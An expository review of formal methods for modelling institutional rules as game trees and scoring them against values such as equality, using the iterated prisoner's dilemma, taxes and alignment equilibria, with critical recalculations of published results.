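1. It reads the boundary rules, which admit Alice and Bob, and then the position rules, which make them both prisoners.
2. It collects the starting facts and attaches them to the root of the tree.
3. It reads the choice rules to list each player's available actions, and draws a branch for each.
4. For each of the four joint moves, it applies the control rules to get the next set of facts. If Alice cooperates and Bob defects, for example, the payoffs become 0 and 9 and the counter becomes 1.
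5. It treats each of the four results as a new root and repeats steps 3 and 4, until the counter reaches 3.

Control rules need to state only what changes. The engine carries over every old fact that does not conflict with a new one, so a rule about payoffs doesn't have to restate a player's name.

The prisoners move at the same time, but a game tree has to put one player first. The engine places Alice's move above Bob's and joins Bob's two decision points into an information set, a group of points that a player cannot tell apart. Bob doesn't know Alice's move when he chooses, so he has to make the same choice at both points. After the round, both players know everything that happened in it.

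The game tree can also represent chance. Under one regulation that Montes and colleagues tried, when both players defect, a fair coin decides which of them gets 9 and which gets 0. They had in mind two countries that both keep polluting until extreme weather damages one of them and the other profits. After mutual defection, the engine adds a chance node with two branches, each with probability 1/2. The tree keeps the two possible results, both very unequal, whereas an ordinary payoff table would show only the average of 4.5 for each player, which looks equal.

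The tree grows quickly because each round multiplies the number of paths by four. Three rounds have 64 possible histories, which take 127 nodes to represent, counting the points between Alice's move and Bob's. Ten rounds would give more than a million paths, and the 200 rounds of Axelrod's first tournament would give more than 10¹²⁰. The engine can build the branches of each round in parallel, but this helps only while there are enough processors.

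Much of this growth is repetition, because with payoffs of 9, 6, 3 and 0, a player's total depends only on how often each player has cooperated. The 64 paths therefore lead to only 16 different pairs of totals. An engine that merged identical situations could handle far longer games under the default rules. The ASL engine keeps every path separate, which uses more memory but preserves the history needed to judge how the players reached their totals.

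### Solving from the last round

The engine leaves the end points without utilities, which are numbers for how much each player values a result. For a standard analysis, the user enters the accumulated payoffs as the utilities, and backward induction then gives the prediction.

If Alice and Bob enter the last round with 6 and 15 points, for example, the solver replaces that round with the result of mutual defection, 9 and 18, because the points they already hold don't change which move is better. It does the same for the other fifteen possible last rounds, then for the four possible second rounds, and finally for the first. The result is the standard prediction that both players defect in every round and finish with 9 points each.

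The method requires solving 21 small tables. Treating the three rounds as one table would be much harder. Each player has 21 decision points with two actions at each, which makes about two million complete plans per player and more than four trillion combinations. Working backwards also ensures that the result is subgame perfect.

The tree does not require the players to be selfish or even rational. A user can put in other utilities or another model of how people choose, and judge the predicted outcomes by any standard. Montes's doctoral thesis, *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents* (2023), combines the language with a method for scoring outcomes against values.

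### Prohibitions and obligations as code

Default rules have priority 0, and added regulations have higher numbers. When two rules conflict, the rule with the higher number overrides the other. An overwriting operator, written ~, lets a regulation cancel the conclusion of a lower-priority rule. For example, "~can defect" removes a permission that a default rule gave. The user sets a threshold, and the engine ignores every rule with a priority above it, so one description can produce several games depending on the threshold. In AI4Europe's open-source *ngames* library, the threshold is an optional setting in the command that builds the tree.

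A regimented rule makes the forbidden action impossible. Montes and colleagues give the example of a rule, with priority 1, that a prisoner whose last two moves were both defections cannot defect. Because the default description does not record streaks, they add a count of consecutive defections, with one control rule that raises it after each defection and another that resets it after cooperation. The finished game tree has no branch for a third defection in a row, so each player has to cooperate at least once in three rounds.

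The coin-flip regulation has priority 2 and includes a choice rule that restores the option to defect. A threshold of 0 therefore gives the ordinary game, a threshold of 1 gives the game with the limit, and a threshold of 2 gives the game with the coin flip but no limit.

A prohibition backed by a sanction leaves the action available but changes its consequences. A higher-priority control rule makes the forbidden action lead to a punishment with probability P, the chance of detection, and to the usual result otherwise. Defection earns 3 more than cooperation, so a fine deters a player who maximises expected points if P times the fine is more than 3. A fine of 8 with a detection rate of 1/2 is enough, because defecting against a cooperator then yields 9 or 1, an average of 5, compared with 6 for cooperating.

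If any part of a default control rule conflicts with what a higher-priority rule has already set, the engine discards the whole default rule. A fine that changes Alice's payoff would therefore also cancel the default update to Bob's, so the new rule must set both payoffs. Conflicts between rules of equal priority are worse, because the result may depend on the rules' order in the file. Montes and colleagues call such a set of rules unsound and leave automatic checks for it to future work.

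Obligations can be written as prohibitions, because obliging a player to take one action means prohibiting all the others. With two actions, an obligation to cooperate is a ban on defecting. If players could also opt out of a round, the obligation would have to prohibit that too, but a single rule against "any action other than cooperating" would cover both. An obligation backed by a sanction works the same way, with the punishment attached to every action other than the required one.

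If the rules prohibit so much that a player has no available action, the engine leaves that player out of the round. In this description the round counter advances only when both players move, so the game would never reach its third round, and the engine would stop only at a separate limit on the depth of the tree.

Each kind of regulation changes the size of the tree:

| Rules in force | Paths after three rounds |
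|---|---|
| Default rules | 64 |
| No third defection in a row | 49 |
| Coin flip after mutual defection | 125 |
| Fine, with each defector detected independently | 729 |

### A test outside the prisoner's dilemma

Montes and colleagues also modelled Axelrod's metanorms game and a fishing game from a 1994 book by Ostrom, Roy Gardner and James Walker. In the fishing game, Alice and Bob each leave the shore for one of two spots, worth 10 and 5. If they meet, each can stay, or move to the other spot and lose 2. If they meet again, they fight. The stronger fisher is more likely to win, and the loser gets −6.

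Two fishers were predicted to fight about half the time under the default rules. When a new rule gave a spot to whoever arrived first, the predicted fights disappeared, but both fishers raced for the better spot. When another rule let a randomly chosen fisher claim a spot by announcing it, the other fisher went elsewhere instead of competing. The example uses several features that the prisoner's dilemma does not, including differences between agents and a role that only one of them holds.

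The prediction for the default rules seems to be wrong. In the published solution, if both fishers arrive at the better spot, Bob always stays and Alice leaves 18% of the time. But Alice wins about 63% of fights, so if Bob stays, staying is worth about 4 to her (0.63 × 10 − 0.37 × 6), while leaving is worth only 3. Staying is even better for her if Bob leaves. Alice should therefore always stay, and Bob should leave or, preferably, go straight to the other spot. With these payoffs, the default rules already prevent a fight, and the stronger fisher gets the better spot. The announcement rule would still make a difference, because a random draw would decide who gets that spot. The error appears to be in how the game was solved, not in the game tree, but it is a reason to check the equilibrium as well as the rules.

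### The Institutional Grammar and the Game Description Language

Crawford and Ostrom's Institutional Grammar separates shared strategies, norms and rules, and splits a statement into five fields. For example, the limit on defection with a sanction added becomes "Prisoners must not defect after two defections in a row, or else they lose 8 points."

| Field | In the example |
|---|---|
| Attributes: whom the statement covers | Prisoners |
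| Deontic: must, may or must not | Must not |
| Aim: the action or outcome | Defect |
| Conditions: when it applies | After two defections in a row |
| Or else: what follows a violation | They lose 8 points |

The initials give the syntax its name, ADICO.

The grammar works well on documents that people wrote for one another. *Patterns in the Transition From Founder-Leadership to Community Governance of Open Source* (2025) draws on it to extract roles, actions and deontics from the written policies of software projects. The grammar can also make distinctions that ASL does not, such as the one in the *Institutional Grammar 2.0 Codebook* (2020) between conditions that bring a statement into force and constraints on the action itself. The "where" part of an ASL rule can hold those conditions, but a constraint on how someone performs an action would have to become part of the action's definition.

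The grammar can record that a community considers defection wrong even if nobody punishes it. ASL has no field for "must not", so a prohibition has to be written as a missing branch in the game tree or a worse result, and a norm that does neither leaves the tree unchanged. However, the grammar does not produce a tree, so Ostrom derived games from such statements by hand. Its syntax was never meant for machines to read.

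An earlier system called MAIA did make it executable, using the ADICO fields to generate a simulation in which agents act. *Institutional AI* (2026), a proposal for governing groups of AI agents, cites MAIA as a demonstration that Ostrom's concepts translate directly into working simulations. MAIA's user has to specify how the agents decide before the simulation can run, usually in a way that is particular to that case. With ASL, the user can build the tree first and choose a model of decision-making afterwards.

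The Game Description Language (GDL) comes from general game playing, a branch of AI in which programs play games from a description of the rules. Its version of the iterated prisoner's dilemma looks much like the ASL one. It specifies the players, the initial state, the legal moves, how the state changes and when the game ends. But GDL has no rule priorities and does not distinguish between an agent, a participant and a role. It also treats the entire description as the rules of the game, so users must edit the description itself to add a regulation.

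GDL also requires the programmer to derive every fact again after each move, even facts that haven't changed. This is easy to get wrong, and the GDL listing that Montes and colleagues print for comparison contains such an error. When both players make the same move, its clauses update only the payoff of the player whose name comes first alphabetically, so Bob's payoff is lost. In ASL, Bob would have kept his old payoff.

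GDL's extensions represent players' information better than ASL does. GDL-II covers hidden information and random moves, although it makes all random outcomes equally likely, and GDL-III covers rules that depend on what players know. ASL allows any probabilities, but the only information it hides from a player is the other player's current move. Researchers still use GDL. *An ASP-based approach to Solving General Stochastic Two-Player Games* (2026) combines it with answer set programming, another form of logic programming, to solve games that involve chance.

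### What the language cannot express

Although ASL has no information rules, it can still let Column see Row's move before choosing. The two act in alternate rounds, with a choice rule that depends on whose turn it is. Noise is harder to represent. In the experiments of Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, players could not tell a partner's accident from a deliberate defection. An ASL control rule can reverse a move at random, but in the resulting tree everyone knows both the intended move and the accident in the next round. ASL therefore cannot model forgiveness under uncertainty, which mattered so much in noisy tournaments.

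The engine also reads the boundary and position rules only once, at the start, so nobody can join the game later, be expelled or change role. A choice rule could take away an offender's actions, but the control rules would then need new versions for rounds in which only one player moves. Montes and colleagues list both limits as future work. They also propose linking situations, so that the outcome of a vote in one could become a rule in another.

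Every game tree the engine builds has a last round, so under the default rules backward induction always predicts permanent defection, and grim trigger cannot sustain cooperation. Any cooperation has to come from a regulation or from a different assumption about the players. This makes the effect of a rule easy to isolate, but it excludes the main reason to expect cooperation without one.

### Related work since 2025

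Much of the recent work on the same problem starts from ordinary language. *From Natural Language to Extensive-Form Game Representations* (Deng, Wang and Savani, 2025) uses language models to turn written descriptions into game trees. Plain prompting often failed when players lacked information, so the system first identifies which decision points a player cannot tell apart and then builds the rest of the tree. It also sends error messages back to the model so that it can correct its output. The best model tested, from the generation of GPT-4o, produced correct trees for all 18 of the paper's new games. The method can represent hidden information, which ASL cannot, but it produces a finished tree without separate rules that a user can switch on and off.

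*LLM-augmented empirical game theoretic simulation for social-ecological systems* (Shi, Frantz and colleagues, 2025) stays closer to Ostrom. It simulates irrigation and fishing in the Amu Darya basin in Central Asia. A language model reads a standardised description of the system and identifies two action situations, one between neighbouring farmers who draw on the same river and one among everyone who fishes in the lake. In one version, an expert can correct the proposed games before a conventional solver computes the equilibrium. Changing the payoffs in that version shaped behaviour more effectively than prompting language models to be altruistic or rational. This supports the idea behind ASL that changing the situation is often better than advising the players.

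Other researchers have worked on the theory of changing rules. In *Changing the Rules of the Game*, Galimullin, Gladyshev and colleagues (2025) present a logic that can express what a modification to a system of agents would achieve. They use it to study how to verify proposed changes and how to find suitable ones, whereas an ASL user has to think of each regulation and then try it. A conference abstract from IASC (2025), the association for the study of the commons, proposes new types for rules that create action situations and a revised framework for linked situations. This is close to the extension that Montes and colleagues had suggested, although it is a tool for analysing policies and not a program.

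ASL predictions usually assume that players reach an equilibrium, which language models may not do. *Artificial Institutions* (2026) tested whether rules matter for such agents by changing the rules of exchange in an artificial market while keeping the agents and payoffs the same. The effect on outcomes was comparable to large differences between model families.

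## Measuring how well a rule serves a value

A game tree shows where a set of rules can lead, but someone still has to decide which results are good. In *Value alignment* (2021), Sierra, Osman and colleagues proposed a way to score how well a rule serves a value such as equality. They used it to compare three rules for taxing the players in an iterated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 9, 6, 3 and 0.

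### Scoring a path

The model consists of states and the actions that lead from one state to another. In the game, a state is the pair of totals (x, y) that Alice and Bob have accumulated, and each round takes them to new totals (x′, y′). A rule changes which totals their actions lead to. Under a tax of one third, for example, mutual cooperation adds 4 to each total instead of 6.

A preference function, written Prf(s, s′), scores the move from state s to state s′ between −1 and 1 with respect to a value. A positive score means the new state is better by that value's standard, and a negative score means it is worse. Each function belongs to one person, so Alice and Bob can both value equality and still score the same round differently.

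Alignment is the average of these scores. For N paths of L rounds each,

alignment = (sum of Prf(s, s′) over every round of every path) / (N × L).

The average is defined over every path the rule allows, but there are usually too many to list, so Sierra and colleagues use a random sample. To compare two rules, they subtract one rule's alignment from the other's.

They gave Alice four preference functions, which they presented as different ways of understanding equality. The formulas are easier to read with a shorthand for inequality:

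G(x, y) = |x − y| / max(x, y).

G is the difference between the two players' totals divided by the richer player's total. It is 0 when they have the same amount and 1 when one of them has nothing.

| Score | What Alice prefers, as described | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | More equal totals | G(x, y) − G(x′, y′) |
| Equality-weighted gain | More equal totals, but only if her own gain is not lower | (1 − G(x′, y′)) × (x′ − x) / x′ |
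| Relative gain | A higher gain for herself, but only if equality is not lower | ½ (x′ − x) / x′ − ½ (y′ − y) / y′ |
| Own gain | A higher gain for herself, regardless of equality | (x′ − x) / x′ |

Suppose that Alice and Bob start with nothing and both cooperate. Alice then defects while Bob cooperates, and in the third round both defect. With 0/0 counted as 0, the scores are:

| Round | Totals | Equality | Equality-weighted gain | Relative gain | Own gain |
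|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 6, 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Only Alice defects | 15, 6 | −0.60 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Both defect | 18, 9 | 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.08 | 0.17 |
| Average | | −0.17 | 0.44 | 0.07 | 0.59 |

In the second round, G rises from 0 to 9/15, so the equality score is −0.6. In the third, G falls to 9/18, so the score is +0.1.

Two of the formulas do not match their descriptions. When Alice exploits Bob in the second round, equality falls sharply, yet both scores that combine gain with equality are positive. The relative-gain score measures whether Alice is getting ahead of Bob, and Bob's score is always the negative of hers.

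### Combining values and people

Members of a community may care about several values and disagree about each of them. Sierra and colleagues describe two ways to combine their scores into a single number. The first combines each person's scores across the values, then combines the results across people. The second combines everyone's scores on each value, then combines the results across values. The order makes no difference if every step is a simple average, but it can with other methods.

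Suppose a new rule scores 0.6 on equality and −0.2 on prosperity for Alice, and the reverse for Bob. The community averages scores across people but takes the lowest score across values, because it does not want to sacrifice any value to another. If it combines the values first, the rule scores −0.2 for both Alice and Bob, so the average is −0.2 and the community opposes the rule. If it combines the people first, each value averages 0.2, so the lowest score is 0.2 and the community supports the rule.

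Simple averages avoid this problem but can hide conflict. Alice's and Bob's relative-gain scores always cancel, so their average is 0 under every rule. In *Measuring Value Alignment*, Barez and Torr (2023) restate the model using Markov decision processes, a standard way to represent step-by-step decisions. They warn that the choice between utilitarian and egalitarian ways of combining preferences can greatly affect the result. *Multi-Value Alignment in Normative Multi-Agent System* (2023) instead treats each value as a separate objective and optimises them all at once, whether or not they are compatible.

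### Three taxes on the dilemma

Sierra and colleagues compared having no tax with two taxes on each round's gains. The graduated tax takes nothing from a gain of 0 or 3, takes 3 from a gain of 6 and takes 5 from a gain of 9. The flat tax takes a third of every gain. The players keep:

| Payoff | No tax | Graduated tax | Flat tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| T, for defecting on a cooperator | 9 | 4 | 6 |
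| R, for mutual cooperation | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| P, for mutual defection | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| S, for cooperating with a defector | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For each comparison, they sampled 20,000 paths of ten rounds. Either one player always made the same move while the other chose at random, or both chose at random. They reported these rankings from Alice's point of view:

| Alice | Bob | Equality | Equality-weighted gain | Relative gain | Own gain |
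|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | Random | Graduated best | Tie | Tie | None, then flat, then graduated |
| Always defects | Random | Graduated best | Tie | Tie | Unclear because of a misprint |
| Random | Always cooperates | Graduated best | Tie | Tie | Tie |
| Random | Always defects | Graduated best | Graduated best | Graduated best | None and graduated tie, flat worst |
| Random | Random | Tie | Tie | Tie | Tie |

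The other two rules tied wherever the graduated tax was best. Sierra and colleagues concluded that a strong supporter of equality should prefer the graduated tax whenever one player's move is fixed. More moderate supporters would prefer it only when Bob always defects and so earns more than Alice.

The after-tax payoffs explain most of the equality column. The flat tax multiplies every total by two thirds. All four scores are ratios of totals, so this factor cancels, and the flat tax should score the same as no tax on every path. It also leaves the strategic problem unchanged. For example, grim trigger can still support cooperation once the chance of another round reaches 1/2.

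The graduated tax reduces inequality because it falls most heavily on the exploiter. A player who cooperates with a defector ends up 9 points behind without the tax and 4 points behind with it. If Alice always defects and Bob plays at random, Bob is on average 73% behind after ten rounds without the tax and 56% behind with it. If Alice always cooperates instead, the tax makes less difference, because it also takes half of what both players earn when they cooperate. She ends 59% behind without the tax and 56% behind with it.

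That tax on cooperation has the side effect of removing the dilemma. Mutual cooperation now pays 3, the same as mutual defection, so the players no longer lose anything by both defecting. Defection still dominates, earning 1 more than cooperation against a cooperator and 3 more against a defector. Grim trigger now needs the chance of another round to be 1, so it cannot sustain cooperation if there is any chance that the game will end.

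The tax revenue also leaves the model, so the scores don't count what the money could do. Two cooperators together pay 6 points a round in tax, while two defectors pay nothing. If the players got the revenue back in equal shares, T, R, P and S would be 6.5, 6, 3 and 2.5. A player who cooperated with a defector would still fall only 4 points behind, but mutual cooperation would again score twice as much as mutual defection. Grim trigger could then support cooperation if the chance of another round were at least 1/7. How we judge the graduated tax therefore depends heavily on where the money goes.

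### What the scores miss

The equality score ignores almost everything that happens along a path. When we add it up over consecutive rounds, the inequality at the end of one round cancels against the inequality at the start of the next. Only the first and last states remain:

average equality score = (G at the start − G at the end) / L.

If Alice exploits Bob for five rounds and Bob then exploits Alice for five, they finish with 45 points each and an equality score of 0. Ten rounds of mutual cooperation or mutual defection also score 0. Treating these games alike is reasonable if equality concerns only what people have in the end, but not if it matters that Bob spent most of the game far behind. Sierra and colleagues suggest that later versions might account for how much the scores fluctuate or give some states more weight than others, and either change could distinguish these games.

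Dividing by L also makes the same final inequality count half as much after twenty rounds as after ten. From an equal start, a ten-round score can only lie between −0.1 and 0, so we should expect small differences between rules.

The score measures change, not how good a state is. Barez and Torr give the example of a car that can be safe, unsafe or in an accident. A rule to always drive slowly scores 0 for safety, because the car starts safe and stays safe. A rule to drive fast when safe scores about −0.22, because some paths lead to an accident. This comparison is sensible, but a car that started in an accident and stayed there would also score 0, so scores are comparable only between rules that start from the same state.

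A more serious problem is that the sampled players do not respond to the tax. Sierra and colleagues treat all transitions as equally likely for simplicity, though they acknowledge that rules can make some states more likely than others. But rules are usually meant to change behaviour. If Alice and Bob are selfish and know when the game will end, they defect in every round under all three rules, and all three rules get a perfect equality score of 0. If they would have cooperated without a tax, they would each have had 60 points after ten rounds. Under the graduated tax they each have 30, whether they both cooperate or both defect. The tax does not make them more equal in either case, and it halves their income if they would otherwise have cooperated. Players might also adopt the score as their goal, which is the idea behind an alignment equilibrium.

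Some of the reported ties are also questionable. Sierra and colleagues explain the tie under fully random play by saying that it leads to an egalitarian society, which none of the rules makes less equal. The players are equal on average across all paths, but on most individual paths one of them finishes ahead. The poorer player ends an average of 28% behind without a tax and 23% behind with the graduated tax, and the two rules differ in alignment by about 0.0045. When Alice always cooperates, they differ by only 0.0026, yet the published table ranks the graduated tax first. Sierra and colleagues give no threshold for calling two rules tied. Sampling error is only about 0.0002 here, so it does not explain the inconsistency.

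The own-gain results are odder still. If Alice always cooperates, she gains either nothing or a fixed amount each round, which is 6 with no tax, 4 with the flat tax and 3 with the graduated tax. The three cases differ only in scale, so if her total starts at 0, her score must be the same under all three rules. But the published order is no tax, flat tax, graduated tax. A starting total above 0 would produce that order, but it would also break some of the ties in the table. Sierra and colleagues do not say where the totals start.

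From a start of 0, the own-gain score does not reflect how much a tax takes from a player in these random games. When the odds are the same in every round, the gain in round t averages 1/t of the total so far, whatever the payoffs are. If Alice gains something in every round, her score over ten rounds therefore averages about 0.29. An Alice who always defects against a random Bob earns 6 points a round without a tax and 3.5 with the graduated tax. That difference would surely matter to a player who cared only about money, but it does not change her expected score.

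### Judging a value by its outcomes

Many of these problems have technical solutions, such as modelling how players respond, choosing a better formula or reporting the size of each difference. A deeper disagreement is over whether we can judge a value by outcomes alone, as Sierra and colleagues openly assume.

Montes and Sierra (2022), in *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, make the fullest case for measuring how well a rule serves a value. They argue that values are too abstract to measure directly, but that in a particular setting they become goals whose fulfilment can be checked. Equality might mean redistributing wealth in tax policy and sharing the chores at home. The approach also suits someone who runs a platform used by other people's agents, because they cannot inspect how the agents reason but can set the rules and observe the results. Montes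 and Sierra also use the resulting scores to search for good rules automatically.

Their main objection to the alternative is that it assumes a rule serves a value instead of testing whether it does. A designer could declare that a tax supports equality, for example, without anyone checking. The graduated tax supports their point, since its harm to cooperation becomes clear only when we work out the payoffs.

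Payoffs leave out part of what people value. Under the graduated tax, mutual cooperation and mutual defection can both add 3 to each player's total. A score based only on the totals would be the same in both cases, although anyone who cares about loyalty would see a large difference.

*Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms* (Serramia, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, 2023) gives each action two scores between −1 and 1 for each value, one for performing the action and one for not performing it. An obligation's score is found by subtracting the second score from the first and halving the result. A prohibition has the same score with the opposite sign. In one example, agents find garbage blocking their way. For civility, cleaning it up scores 0.8 and leaving it scores 0, so an obligation to clean scores 0.4. For timeliness, the obligation scores −0.5. Civility counts twice as much as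 timeliness, so the obligation's total score is 2 × 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.3.

By this method, a ban on defecting against someone who has just cooperated could score well for loyalty even if it left everyone's payoffs unchanged. The tax scores miss this. But the ban would get the same score if everyone ignored it, so the method is a poor guide to what a rule will achieve.

Researchers disagree even about how to label these approaches. Montes and Sierra describe earlier work by Serramia's group as implicitly deontological, meaning that it judges conduct by duties rather than results, but Serramia and colleagues call their own approach "inherently utilitarian". In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) analysed 172 papers and found that definitions of value alignment were diverse, often shallow and sometimes missing.

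In *A Computational Framework for Human Values*, Osman and d'Inverno (2024) represent a value as a branching structure that runs from an abstract idea, such as fairness, down to properties that a computer can check. These properties can concern outcomes or, like a rule that lying is never acceptable, the actions themselves. To measure alignment, they multiply how well behaviour satisfies each property by that property's importance, then average the results. For the prisoner's dilemma, one property could require similar final totals and another could forbid exploiting a cooperator.

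The main example is uHelp, an app through which people ask their social network for everyday help. A community of single mothers understood fairness as a balance between giving and receiving help. A community supporting older people rejected that definition because its older members mostly needed help, so it chose to divide the work evenly among the volunteers. The example is a good argument for letting communities define their own values. It also shows how easily a definition can be wrong, because the published formula for the balance between giving and receiving rewards people who request more help than they offer.

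Another approach is to learn the definition from people's judgements. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025) assumes that people can rank options by how well each serves a value, even if they cannot put a number on it. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) extends this to whole sequences of states and actions. People compare two sequences at a time, on each value and overall. Someone could therefore rank ten rounds of cooperation above ten rounds in which each player exploits the other five times, even though both get the same equality score.

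The algorithm then learns one shared meaning for each value and groups people by how they weight the values, rather than averaging everyone together. In one of two simulated environments, however, only 47% of the groups' learned policies were exactly on the true set of best trade-offs, compared with 41% for an earlier method.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume that people in a society nearly agree on what each value means and differ mainly in how important they think it is. Sierra and colleagues assumed the opposite when they gave equality four meanings. Survey data that Serramia and colleagues used suggest that agreement may not extend across countries. Among people who considered religion important, their average score for attitudes to adoption by same-sex couples was 0.44 in Sweden and −0.64 in Albania. A difference in the weight given to religion would not explain why the two groups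 judged the same action in opposite ways.

Letting people define values freely also has a drawback. Sierra and colleagues accept any function with scores between −1 and 1, so the own-gain formula counts as a way of valuing equality even though it ignores Bob. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) argues for "thick" models of value, which put more structure on what can count as a value, for example by requiring a justification that connects the value to real human situations and practices. This requirement would probably exclude own gain as a meaning of equality, though people would still have to agree on what counts as a good justification.

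Sileno and Zurek (2026), in *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs*, propose treating norms as constraints, which an action either satisfies or violates, and values as objectives, which it can serve to a greater or lesser degree. An agent first rules out actions that violate a norm, then chooses the one that best serves its values. In the prisoner's dilemma, a community could forbid players from exploiting a cooperator and use equality or total income to choose among the other options. An observer can often check immediately whether an action breaks a rule, whereas outcomes may take time to appear and be hard to attribute to anyone.

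Outcomes still matter because, as Sileno and Zurek point out, a constraint may exclude very good behaviour or fail to promote the values it was supposed to protect. Even a community that forbids certain actions on principle needs to know what it loses by forbidding them.

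## Which strategies are stable when players care about equality or gain

The players in the tax comparison either chose at random or always made the same move, so none of them was pursuing a goal. In *Value-Alignment Equilibrium in Multiagent Systems*, Montes and Sierra (2021) asked which strategies would be stable if Alice and Bob each tried to maximise a score for equality or for personal gain. The game was the iterated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 9, 6, 3 and 0, and no taxes or other added rules.

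### An equilibrium in scores

Montes and Sierra keep the earlier formula for alignment, an average of preference scores over paths of play, but let the players' strategies determine the paths. Each pair of strategies has one alignment for Alice and one for Bob. An alignment equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can raise their own alignment by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. A set of strategies has Pareto optimal alignment if no other set would raise one player's alignment without lowering another's.

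These are the usual definitions of Nash equilibrium and Pareto optimality with scores in place of payoffs. If the game lasts one round and each player's score is their payoff, an alignment equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium. The new definitions are useful because they allow players to hold different values, so we can ask what happens when a player who cares about equality meets one who cares about points.

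Montes and Sierra left open when an alignment equilibrium exists. For games of fixed length, Nash's theorem guarantees one if the players can randomise over all their strategies, because treating each player's average score as their payoff at the end makes this an ordinary finite game. The theorem gives no such guarantee when a study allows only a few strategies.

Alignment equilibrium differs from the similarly named value-norm equilibrium, which Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026) describe in *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*. A community is in value-norm equilibrium when its members' values and the norms that govern them support each other. If they conflict, the community can revise its norms or its members can reconsider their values. In an alignment equilibrium, the values and rules stay fixed and only the strategies change. Ajmeri and colleagues set out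 a research agenda and do not yet have a working model.

### The two scores

After each round, the equality score compares the players' totals, x and y:

equality = 1 − 2|x − y| / (x + y).

The equality score is the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality, rescaled to run from 1 when the players' totals are equal to −1 when one player has everything. Both players always get the same score.

Unlike the earlier equality score, this one counts inequality during the game. If Alice exploits Bob for five rounds and Bob then exploits Alice for five, the game now scores about −0.29 because Bob was behind for most of it. Ten rounds of mutual cooperation score 1.

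The gain score ranks the four possible payoffs and spaces them evenly, so that 0, 3, 6 and 9 score −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1. With this payoff table, that is the same as

gain = (payoff in the round) / 4.5 − 1.

A player who maximises the gain score therefore also maximises expected points. With other payoffs the two goals could differ, because the gain score depends only on the ranking.

### Two players who cooperate at random

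In the first experiment, Alice and Bob each cooperated with a fixed probability in every round. Montes and Sierra simulated 10,000 paths of ten rounds for each pair of probabilities on a ten-by-ten grid, and reported these equilibria:

| Values | Reported equilibrium | Pareto optimal? |
|---|---|---|
| Both equality | Any pair of equal probabilities | Some of them are |
| Both gain | Both always defect | No |
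| One gain, one equality | Both always defect | No |

The gain results are easy to confirm. If Alice cooperates with probability p and Bob with probability q, her average gain score is

−1/3 − 2p/3 + 4q/3.

Alice does best with p = 0 whatever Bob does, and the same is true for Bob. They each end up with −1/3, although each would get 1/3 if both always cooperated.

In the mixed pairing, Alice seeks gain and Bob cares only about equality. Alice always defects, so Bob can keep their totals equal only by always defecting too. One gain-seeking player is therefore enough to lead to mutual defection. By Bob's own standard nothing has gone wrong, since his equality score is a perfect 1.

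The equality score allows this because it rewards matching the other player, not cooperating. Each cooperative move lowers a player's score by 3 points and raises the partner's by 6, so it shifts the gap between them by 9. The totals are equal exactly when both players have cooperated the same number of times, even if that number is zero. Montes and Sierra also observe that equality gives neither player a reason to cooperate more.

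The reported line of equilibria rests on confusing matching the partner's moves with matching the partner's probability of cooperating. In a single round, a player scores 1 if the moves match and −1 if they don't. When Bob cooperates with probability q, Alice expects 2q − 1 from cooperating and 1 − 2q from defecting. She should therefore always defect if q is below 1/2 and always cooperate if it is above 1/2. Copying Bob's probability is a best reply only when q is 0, 1/2 or 1.

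Over ten rounds the incentive to deviate is weaker, because chance differences tend to even out, but not all strategies on the line are stable. When Bob cooperates 10% of the time, Alice's equality score is about 0.67 if she does the same and 0.74 if she never cooperates. Sampling error is far too small to explain that difference.

The players share one score, and swapping the players doesn't change it. When both cooperate with equal probability, a small change by one player therefore moves the score half as far as the same change by both. So wherever the score rises or falls between the ends of the line, either player could improve it alone, and the point is not an equilibrium. The score is 1 when nobody cooperates, falls to about 0.44 when both cooperate roughly 40% of the time, and rises back to 1 when both always cooperate. The only equilibria on the line are therefore the two ends and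 the lowest point, which is the least equal.

### Equality and income together

Someone who cares about equality usually cares about income too. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, proposed a model in which a player with x points, facing a partner with y, has a utility of

x − α × (points behind the partner) − β × (points ahead of the partner).

The weight α on being behind is at least as large as the weight β on being ahead, because people generally mind being behind more. β is at least 0 and less than 1. At β = 1/2, a player who is ahead is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the partner.

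In a single round with payoffs of 9, 6, 3 and 0, defecting against a cooperator is worth 9 − 9β to Alice and cooperating is worth 6, so she prefers to cooperate if β is above 1/3. Against a defector, she gets 3 by defecting and −9α by cooperating, so she always defects. If both players have β above 1/3, they are in a Stag Hunt, where mutual cooperation is worth twice as much to each as mutual defection.

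If Bob is selfish, the outcome is mutual defection again. Fehr and Schmidt found the same pattern in larger groups, where under some conditions one selfish player can lead everyone else to contribute nothing to a shared good, even if the others care strongly about equity. So players who care about equality can be led to defect even without the unusual goal that Montes and Sierra gave the equality-seeker. That goal does change how much a player loses when mutual cooperation gives way to mutual defection. A player with Fehr and Schmidt's preferences loses 3, while a player with the pure equality score loses nothing.

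### One player who remembers the last round

In the second experiment, Bob still cooperated with a fixed probability, but Alice could respond to the previous round. She chose her first move by coin flip and then used one of three strategies: tit for tat; "mostly cooperate", which defects only if both players defected in the last round; or "mostly defect", which cooperates only if both cooperated.

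"Mostly defect" is grim trigger with a random opening, so once either player has defected, Alice defects for the rest of the game. "Mostly cooperate" reverses this rule, and Alice cooperates for the rest of the game once either player has cooperated.

Several of the reported equilibria fail when we check them against the definition:

| Alice's value | Bob's value | Reported equilibrium | Equilibrium on recalculation |
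|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | Equality | Tit for tat or "mostly cooperate"; Bob always cooperates | Both of these, and "mostly defect" with Bob always defecting |
| Gain | Gain | Tit for tat or "mostly defect"; Bob always defects | Only "mostly defect" |
| Gain | Equality | Tit for tat or "mostly defect"; Bob always defects | Only "mostly defect" |
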